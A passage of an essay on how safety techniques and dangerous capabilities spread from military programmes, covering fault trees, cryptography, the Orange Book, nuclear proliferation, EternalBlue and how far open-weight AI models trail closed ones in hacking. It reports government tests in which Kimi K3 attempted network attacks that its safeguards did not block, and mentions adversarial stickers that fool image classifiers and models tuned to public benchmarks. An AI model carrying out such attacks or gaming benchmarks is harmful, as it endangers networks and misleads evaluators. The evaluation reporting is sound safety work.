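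Ding's argument therefore depends heavily on the contrast between Russia and China, but those cases also differed in urgency. In the early 1990s American officials feared that a collapsing Russian state would lose control of thousands of warheads, and Congress paid generously to prevent it. American officials had no comparable fear about China. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of urgency from that of trust between scientists. The theory also addresses only whether a donor can transfer a technique, so it does not cover cases like Britain's, where the recipient did not want it.

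RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL case to AI. It argues that the United States may again want its competitors to be safer, for its own sake, but that technical help with safety could also advance China's AI capabilities. Its cautious option is to discuss risk management procedures and incident reporting. In Ding's terms, these are simple ideas that can be shared with little close contact.

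RAND also argues that later cooperation may depend on experts getting to know one another now. Such contact has shrunk in nuclear security. The two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but the American non-profit NTI (2026) writes that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. In July 2026 the centre hosted unofficial talks between experts instead.

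### Fault trees, from missiles to airliners and reactors

Fault tree analysis left the nuclear missile programme much more easily, because engineers can use it without learning anything about missiles. They start with an accident they want to prevent and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Ericson (2000), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs with developing the method in about 1961 to examine the launch controls of the Air Force's Minuteman missile. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* gives the date as 1962, when Bell Labs completed its study of the launch controls.

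Boeing gives the example of an aircraft that veers off the runway after landing. The runway is slippery, there is a severe crosswind, and the antiskid unit, which stops the wheels from locking, has failed. The engineer joins these conditions with an AND gate if it takes all three to cause the accident, or with an OR gate if any one would be enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the antiskid unit fails on 1 landing in 10,000, the runway is slippery on 1 in 20 and the crosswind is severe on 1 in 50. If the three are independent, the AND gate multiplies them:

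0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0000001

That is one accident in 10 million landings. Now suppose that a failed antiskid unit needs only one of the two weather conditions to cause the accident. The weather conditions go through an OR gate, which adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap so as not to count it twice:

0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.0000069

The accident is now 69 times as likely, at about one in 145,000 landings. The assumption of independence also affects the result, because storms bring both rain and wind. If the crosswind is severe on 1 in 5 slippery landings, the original AND calculation gives one accident in a million landings instead of one in 10 million.

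Real fault trees are too large to work out by hand. A tree with 200 gates can have millions of paths to the accident, so Boeing used computers to simulate random failures and record which combinations caused it. Simulating rare accidents directly could take about 275 hours of computer time. A statistical method that makes failures artificially common, then corrects for this, reduced that to about 17 minutes.

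Boeing demonstrated the method on the nose-wheel steering of a theoretical airliner. In the simulation, most of the risk came from a few parts, such as valves that could jam and a linkage that could come apart. Five design changes cut the estimated rate of steering loss during take-off by 64 per cent, from 0.012 to 0.0043 per 100,000 flight hours. The failure rates came from Air Force and Navy maintenance records and from almost every airline outside the communist countries, so the calculation benefited from both military and civilian experience.

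Fault tree analysis moved from the Minuteman missile programme into civilian use largely through Boeing. Dave Haasl, an engineer at the company, recognised its value in 1963, and Boeing applied it to the whole Minuteman system from 1964. Engineers presented the first papers on it at a public conference in Seattle in June 1965, and Boeing began using it on commercial aircraft in about 1966. Because Boeing built both missiles and airliners, it could move the method between them without persuading an outside customer.

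The nuclear industry had wanted something similar for years. General Electric ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, where its statistics director wrote a memo in 1953 proposing to calculate the chance of a disaster from a chain of small failures. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the company failed to produce realistic figures because its statisticians were unfamiliar with the reactors and its engineers with the statistics. In 1964 General Electric staff admitted that they had been unable to build a working model. A few years later, the company and others in the industry became interested in fault trees after seeing how the Minuteman programme used them.

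Regulators were more cautious. Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that analysts had adequate failure data or that real accidents would follow their models. The commission nevertheless began a full study of reactor risk in 1972, about ten years after Bell Labs developed the method, and its successor published the result in October 1975.

People still needed some teaching to use the method after it was published. From 1975 the regulator ran a course for more than 200 of its staff and contractors, and Haasl, by then at a private institute, was one of the teachers. He also co-wrote the course's textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which was intended to make available "a set of otherwise undocumented material" on building and evaluating fault trees. So some of the know-how had passed from person to person for nearly twenty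 years.

NASA used fault trees in the 1960s and then largely gave them up. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home. That result discouraged the agency from calculating risks this way until the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Bartel adds that NASA's figures had large uncertainties, so the agency had some reason to doubt them as well as a motive to ignore bad news.

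According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the nuclear industry began using such risk calculations itself after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, although regulators had published their study four years earlier. In both reactors and spaceflight, it took an accident for the method to become routine, even though secrecy was no longer an obstacle.

### Secret discoveries in cryptography

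Cryptographers have better reasons than safety engineers to keep their methods secret. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first because their work gains value when others use it. Cryptography, he writes, is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little about it as possible.

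Ellis was writing about public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Until then, they had always needed to share one, usually by sending it with a trusted courier. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces Ellis's solution to an unknown Bell researcher in the Second World War, who suggested that the receiver could add noise to a telephone line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it to recover the message. Ellis saw that if the receiver helped to disguise the message, the sender might not need a secret.

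In a small example, the receiver chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver uses the two primes to work out a secret exponent, 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. The number 33 is easy to factor, but real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and an ordinary computer would take far too long to recover them from their product by any standard method.

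Ellis showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a colleague at GCHQ, found a practical version based on primes in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson described a related way to agree on a key in 1974. None of them could publish. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working openly in California, published the general idea and their own key exchange method in 1976. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a scheme very close to Cocks's in 1977.

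The public therefore got the general idea about six years after Ellis, and a practical system less than four years after Cocks. GCHQ acknowledged the work only in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's report and days after he died. *Early-70's PKC papers available online* (Gutmann, 1998) reported that the main papers were online by February 1998. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported the release of two "newly declassified" Ellis papers in March 2016, although at least one seems to have been among those already online.

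The six-year delay probably made few people less safe. Hardly any civilians exchanged confidential messages by computer in the early 1970s, and computers were too slow to make the method convenient. Public-key encryption did not reach ordinary users until the 1990s, when web browsers began using it to protect purchases, so most of the wait came after publication. Continued secrecy after that point had little effect on anyone's protection, though it kept the British mathematicians from receiving credit.

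This was partly luck, because the delay ended in 1976 through independent rediscovery rather than a decision by GCHQ. If nobody else had found the method, shoppers on the early web might have had to do without it. Open researchers also extended the idea. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* notes that such signatures can authorise a nuclear attack or validate an internet order for wine.

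US officials let civilians use an encryption standard without telling them about an attack it was designed to resist. A banking customer had asked IBM to encrypt messages from cash machines. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted for civilian use in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that by 1974 IBM's team knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and had built DES to resist it. IBM kept its reasoning secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which feared that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries if IBM published it.

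The attack compares pairs of messages. DES mixes message bits with key bits using XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. For example, mixing the key 1101 into the messages 1010 and 0110 gives 0111 and 1011. The results differ in the first two places, just as the original messages did. Mixing in the key doesn't change where the messages differ, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

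DES then passes the bits through lookup tables called S-boxes, and repeats the whole process for 16 rounds. If a particular difference going into a table usually produces the same difference coming out, the attacker can predict a pattern through many rounds and use it to work out the key. IBM chose tables in which no such prediction would succeed more than one time in four. It also arranged them so that a pattern had to pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. Over the 12 rounds that the best attack has to predict, that makes about 19 tables:

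(1/4)¹⁹ ≈ 1 in 275 billion

This limit is rough because it treats the tables as independent. The best attack known when Coppersmith wrote required the victim's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which would take about five years at a million messages a second.

Coppersmith helped to design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, but outsiders' results support the account. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) made the attack public in July 1990, when IBM had known of it for about 16 years. Biham and Shamir could break an 8-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Their first attack did not break the full 16 rounds, and DES's tables resisted the method far better than random tables would have.

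Customers who bought DES equipment thus had the safeguard about three years after its discovery, while the public learned about the attack 13 years later. This resembles the split route of publishing a safeguard and holding back the capability. People who used other ciphers were left less safe, because the designers of those ciphers did not know what to defend against. NTT, Japan's telephone company, published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and attacks of this kind soon broke it. Anyone who had discovered the technique in secret could have read messages encrypted with such ciphers without the users knowing.

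Secrecy also made some people trust DES less. Many suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the unexplained tables. They were wrong about the tables, and the NSA had helped to protect users against a secret attack, but they had reason to be wary. The NSA had also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The two settled on 56, which made trying every key 256 times as fast as with 64. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key this way in under three days.

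### The Orange Book

Openness does not ensure adoption either. In 1983 the Pentagon published the Orange Book, named after its cover, which set out criteria for judging whether a computer was secure enough for government work. Any manufacturer could read it and ask the government to evaluate a product, without the secrecy that surrounded cryptography. According to Chokhani (1992), the evaluation programme aimed to make secure commercial products widely available and to teach established manufacturers how to build them.

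The Orange Book graded systems from D, for those that failed, up to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user, let owners control access to their files and keep a record of who did what. Higher grades added compulsory rules based on secrecy labels. An A1 system also needed a formal mathematical design and a demonstration that it met those rules.

The compulsory rules came from how armed forces handle documents. Someone cleared for Secret cannot read a Top Secret file, and cannot copy Secret material into an unclassified one. But the basic model lets a person with a low clearance write into a more secret file, because that leaks nothing. These priorities are wrong for a bank, which worries more about a clerk changing an account's balance than about a clerk reading it. *What to Do?*, a slide from a 1997 talk, says the Orange Book "doesn't protect the right things" and calls for a new model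 and for customers who will buy products built on it.

Evaluation was also slow. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the government moved from funding its own secure systems to evaluating commercial ones, which took vendors a great deal of time and money. Microsoft released version 3.5 of its Windows NT operating system in 1994 and received a C2 rating for it in 1995, when it was already selling the next version. The rating covered only computers with no network connection, and few companies wanted to buy an older version and use it offline.

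The top grade, A1, was hard for engineers to meet. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997) explains that it was impractical to eliminate "covert channels", in which one program signals to another indirectly, for instance by keeping the disk busy or idle in a pattern. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent years on a system intended to meet A1 but cancelled it in 1990 because it saw too few buyers to justify the cost.

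Many potential users outside defence did not know the Orange Book well. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that manufacturers, managers, auditors and insurers varied in how familiar they were with it, partly because its vocabulary differed from theirs. Schneier's *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001) counted the Orange Book among a series of efforts that never produced the comprehensive standard the industry needed.

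The standard partly succeeded. With the slogan "C2 by '92", the government told vendors that official buyers expected the basic controls. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective by someone who worked with the standard, argues that this was one of the reasons Microsoft built stronger security into Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows. The simple parts of the standard reached hundreds of millions of people because a large customer asked for them and ordinary companies also had a use for passwords and access records. The costly parts mainly served people with classified files and did not spread beyond them.

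### DARPA's tools for AI

DARPA has tried to avoid some of these delays by making its AI safety tools public from the start. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which ran from about 2020 to 2024, studied inputs that trick AI systems. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system misclassify it as a speed limit sign.

In December 2021, while the research was still under way, the programme's teams released several tools to the public. Armory is a test platform that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions to make results comparable. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patterns designed to fool object detectors. Google researchers contributed training material on how to test a defence properly. DARPA also used the programme to improve and spread an existing civilian tool,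 the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had released in 2018. The tools help developers find out whether a defence works, but researchers still have no defence that reliably stops determined attackers.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA (2024) required teams to agree to release their systems before they could accept prizes or enter the final. Prizes totalled $29.5 million. When the organisers announced the result in August 2025, four of the seven finalists' systems were already available, according to *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (DiMolfetta, 2025). The other three were released later.

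The systems improved quickly. In the 2024 semifinal, the teams together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. In the final, they found 54 and patched 43. The success rate in the final depends on the total number of planted flaws, which DARPA reports differently in two places. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the ceremony, gives a total of 70, so the systems found 77 per cent and patched 61 per cent. DARPA's written announcement gives 63, so they found 86 per cent and patched 68 per cent. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models.

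The results on the 18 real flaws were less even. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs but none of the six in programs written in C, a language common in operating systems and industrial equipment. The sample is tiny, but the gap matters for safety because repairing flaws helps the defender, while a system that only finds them is about as useful to an attacker, and attackers can download these systems too.

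This technique also had a civilian customer from the beginning. The health research agency ARPA-H joined the contest to protect hospitals, whose equipment is often old and hard to update. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* presents the systems as a way to protect patient data as well as hospitals.

How widely the systems have been used since their release is harder to establish. The teams built them for the contest's cloud computers and rules, which strictly prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). A volunteer who maintains a small program has different needs, such as low computing costs and a chance to check each patch. Trail of Bits also prepared a version that runs on an ordinary laptop. By April 2026, maintainers in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could instead use a general-purpose commercial model to find flaws.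 The contest may prove to have mattered more for showing that automatic repair was possible than for the programs it produced.

### How long each technique took

The delays below start when people inside the original programme had the technique. Most of the dates are accurate only to the year.

| Technique | Start | Public account | Delay | Use outside the programme | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
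| PALs, the basic idea | 1961 | 1962 | 1 year | Soviet locks, date and American influence unclear | Unknown |
| Fault tree analysis | 1961–62 | 1965 | 3–4 years | Airliners about 1966, reactor study 1972 | 4–5 years, 10–11 years |
| Public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 by academics, 1997 by GCHQ | 6 years, 28 years | Web browsers, mid-1990s | About 25 years |
| Resistance to differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 by academics, 1994 by IBM | 16 years, 20 years | DES, 1977 | 3 years |
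| Orange Book, basic controls | 1983 | 1983 | None | Windows NT, 1993 | 10 years |
| AI Cyber Challenge systems | 2025 | 2025 | None | Early use only | Not yet known |

Classification caused the longest delays in publication, but these delays are a poor guide to how long users waited for protection. DES customers had their safeguard 13 years before anyone could explain it to them. Users of public-key encryption waited almost two decades after academics published the method, because it needed cheap computers and a reason for strangers to trade online. Secrecy did the most harm to designers who had not worked on the favoured product, such as those who built FEAL. Companies without connections were in a similar position during the Second World War, when they lost access to secret inventions.

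Complexity slowed the spread of even those techniques that nobody was hiding. Reactor engineers could read about fault trees from 1965, but ten years later the regulator still needed a former Boeing engineer to help teach its staff about them. Teaching people about a modern permissive action link (PAL) in the same way would reveal details of the warhead. An AI safeguard that developers can install from published code should spread more like fault trees did. One that depends on how a company trained its model may require contact close enough to reveal how to build the model.

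The most consistent difference between the techniques that spread and those that didn't is whether someone outside the military programme wanted the technique and could use it in their own business. Boeing had airliners to sell, IBM had a bank as a customer, and General Electric had spent more than a decade looking for a way to calculate reactor risk. Neither the Orange Book's higher grades nor PALs in Britain had such a buyer.

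These cases probably make military programmes look more open than they are, because the table cannot include safety techniques that are still secret. GCHQ's work would have been missing from any version written before December 1997. DARPA's rule that prize-winners must publish addresses this secrecy by securing a commitment to release the work before there is anything to classify. But the rule does not provide people with the time to install the result, such as hospital technicians or volunteer programmers.

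## How dangerous capabilities leave each channel

Dangerous capabilities can leave a research programme when the owner shares them with an ally or customer, sells them to anyone who pays, or loses them to spies or leaks by insiders. A rival may also develop the same capabilities independently. A military channel can forbid sharing and sale, but spies and leakers are harder to stop, and its secrecy rules do not bind a foreign laboratory working alone.

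### Peaceful nuclear help

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful use. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States declassified a large body of reactor research, trained foreign scientists and helped other countries build research reactors. Recipients promised not to use the help for weapons.

In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied heavy water for the reactor. It started up in 1960 and, like any reactor that runs on uranium, produced plutonium. India then built a plant to separate the plutonium, using chemistry that American scientists had published. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS.

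India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its word. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. Governments had openly supplied the reactor, the heavy water and much of the training, so nobody had needed to steal anything.

Pakistan's route to enriched uranium began with theft from Urenco, the European centrifuge consortium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in 1972. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating German documents about a newer centrifuge. Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan, became suspicious and warned their employer, which later moved Khan to less sensitive work. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made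 the parts.

The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the designs, since Pakistan could buy many components from European firms. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By then Khan's network was selling centrifuge technology abroad, and its customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2000 Khan's laboratory handed out brochures at an arms fair in Karachi.

Urenco was a civilian business, but its designs were classified. Security failed at a subcontractor, which used a metallurgist as a translator and gave him far more access than his job required.

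### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

India and Pakistan are famous cases because they built bombs, but most countries that received civilian nuclear help never did. To find out whether the help made a difference, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he reports that taking part in at least one agreement made a country about six times as likely to start a weapons programme. Civilian help had a larger effect still when combined with military disputes with other countries.

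Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed. Leaders may not want a bomb when they sign the agreement, but a later threat makes the option tempting. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, increased the risk in this analysis.

A sixfold increase can still leave the risk low, because only 15 countries in the data began a weapons programme. If a country without an agreement had a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a programme in any year, its chance over 20 years would be about 1 per cent. Multiplying the annual chance by six would raise that to about 6 per cent.

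Causation may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian nuclear agreements. Fuhrmann points out that no country began a weapons programme after 1955 without first receiving civilian help, but most countries capable of such a programme had signed some kind of agreement by then, which makes the pattern less striking.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks the type of nuclear help a country receives matters more than the amount. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. On this view, ordinary cooperation on reactors is much less dangerous.

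Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that between 1954 and 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than other countries. Such programmes add technical skill, but they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect. A country that depends on imported fuel and parts for its power stations also has more to lose from sanctions.

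Fuhrmann's agreements include training and research reactors, whereas Miller studied programmes to generate electricity. CIRUS never generated electricity, so it is a better example of Fuhrmann's concern than of Miller's. Khan's theft fits neither study well, because Pakistan got its centrifuges without an agreement. A supplier can require inspections of a reactor it sells and threaten to stop fuel deliveries, but it can't use these controls when someone steals the technology.

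Sharing civilian nuclear technology probably raises the risk of weapons proliferation somewhat, and most of that risk probably comes from a few technologies. A supplier that withholds enrichment and plutonium separation can share many others at much lower risk.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The American bomb programme was military, secret and guarded, but several people inside it passed information to the Soviet Union. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and joined Los Alamos in August 1944. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently supplied information about the same design.

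The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress concluded that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Using Soviet sources, the historian David Holloway similarly estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence.

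The United States had tested its own bomb in July 1945, so its monopoly lasted about four years. If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it shortened that monopoly by between a fifth and a third. Soviet scientists did the rest of the work themselves. They checked the stolen information with their own experiments, partly because they feared it was a trick. A shortage of uranium also held them back for much of the time. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful.

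Some of what the Soviets learned about the atomic bomb was public. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had made the bomb, and a Russian translation soon followed. The attack on Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb would work.

Compartmentalisation limited what David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, could pass to the Soviet Union. He saw only parts of the device and produced crude sketches of them. Klaus Fuchs, another spy, worked in the theoretical division, where he needed to understand the whole design. The free discussion that helped Los Alamos solve problems therefore also made a spy there more dangerous.

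### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a hacking tool that the NSA built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. During that time, every organisation with the affected software, including American hospitals and government offices, was exposed to a flaw it did not know about and so could not repair.

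On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other stolen NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group obtained them.

On 12 May, hackers working for North Korea, according to the American and British governments, used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that the trusts cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

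NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world, partly through the same leaked tool. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so the safeguard lead was positive for anyone who installed updates promptly. Many organisations had not installed the patch, including the English health trusts that WannaCry infected. Some of these trusts were running versions of Windows so old that Microsoft no longer routinely supported them.

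The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to obtain NSA tools of this kind. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using related tools since at least March 2016, more than a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack. If so, using a cyber weapon can let others copy it, even if the agency's own computers are secure.

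Governments and criminals can also buy hacking tools. Private companies sell them to police forces and intelligence agencies, officially with controls on who may use them. In 2024 Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had used attack code identical or strikingly similar to code from two such companies, Intellexa and NSO Group. Google did not know how the hackers got it. Open sale can spread a capability faster than theft, as commercial drones in Ukraine showed, but a company that sells a secret software flaw has an interest in keeping it from everyone except paying customers.

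### How long a secret lasts

A government that finds a flaw in common software can report it or keep it for spying. Keeping it makes more sense if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how likely that is.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND used rare data on more than 200 secret software flaws from a group that develops tools to exploit them. They estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of such a stock within a year. But in *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws reported to the makers of web browsers, the Android phone system and other software, and concluded that at least two parties independently found 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year.

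Each study probably misses some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart would not know if a foreign intelligence agency had found one of the flaws in the RAND data and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues could not detect secret finders either, and their data come from products that many people search for flaws to earn rewards. The flaws in their data may also have been easier to find than those that professionals chose to keep. The best estimate of rediscovery for a government's stock might therefore lie between the two results, closer to one or the other depending on the software.

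To see how rediscovery combines with leaks, let *L* be the rate at which a secret leaks per year, including through theft, and *R* the rate at which others rediscover it. On average, the owner has it exclusively for:

expected exclusive possession = 1 ÷ (*L* + *R*) years

With invented values of *L* = 0.2 and *R* = 0.5, the expected time is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5), or about 1.4 years. Preventing every leak would reduce *L* to zero but raise the expected time only to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 years, a gain of about seven months for the owner.

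A rate of 0.5 is slightly different from a 50 per cent chance each year. It gives a 39 per cent chance of rediscovery in the first year, because the formula for that chance is 1 − e^(−0.5). Turning the calculation around converts the two 2017 estimates into rates:

| Estimate | Found by others within a year | *R* | Expected years with no leaks | Expected years if *L* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
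| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 0.06 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Herr and colleagues, lower figure | 15% | 0.16 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Herr and colleagues, higher figure | 20% | 0.22 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

If Ablon and Bogart are right, most of the danger to a secret comes from weaknesses in its owner's security, and stopping leaks could more than quadruple the secret's expected life. Under the higher estimate from Herr and colleagues, stopping leaks would almost double it.

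The formula assumes that both rates are constant, so a ten-year-old secret is as likely to escape next year as a new one. In practice, the rates change over time. Soviet physicists got closer to a bomb every year whether or not their spies succeeded, and a secret becomes easier to leak as more people learn it. The 17-year figure shows how rough the assumption is, because Ablon and Bogart put the average life of a flaw in their data at 6.9 years.

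It also assumes that leaks and rediscovery are independent, but rivals can learn from a partial leak where to look, and after Hiroshima even a government with no spies knew that the research could succeed. *R* is the combined rate for all rivals. Five laboratories with a rate of 0.1 each have a combined rate of 0.5, so a secret that would be safe from any one of them may not last long against all five.

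### How far open-weight models trail

In AI, rivals need a model about as capable as the original, rather than one particular flaw. The most visible measure of how quickly they get one is how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, take to catch up. Developers release these models deliberately, but for the company that reached the capability first, the capability has left the channel.

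*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains how the lag between closed and open-weight models affects safety. The most capable models have so far been closed, meaning users can reach them only through services the developer controls. While that lasts, defenders with access can prepare, and in 2026 some of them got access early. Once a similarly capable model is available for download, nobody can withdraw it, monitor its users or reliably stop them from removing its safeguards.

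The institute compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before. On a longer simulated attack, it matched a model almost seven months older. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, came to similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

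Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability and has a separate index for hacking. Barry used the hacking index in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that judges models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the US government's estimate for GLM-5.3.

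| Source | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Hacking, open models | 5.7 |
| The Straits Times, on the US estimate | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
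| *How far behind are open models?* | General capability, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General capability, private benchmarks | 8–10 |

Most of the figures fall between four and seven months. The larger lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on public tests than their general ability justifies, perhaps because their developers trained them with those tests in mind.

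It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's newer figure for the lag in hacking is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but the general lag in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. An average also hides sudden advances. AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that it saw in closed models in April 2026.

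Newspaper figures can understate how far open models trail the best closed ones, because matching one American model takes less time than matching the best. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that an open model caught up with a closed American one in 93 days. The same model was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on another index.

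### Kimi K3 and its successors

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment before that date, British and American government testers found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser, and scored how far they got towards a working attack. The other used a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average score for the American models on the browser test comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

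| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws, average score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws, full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

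The assessment was preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from those models.

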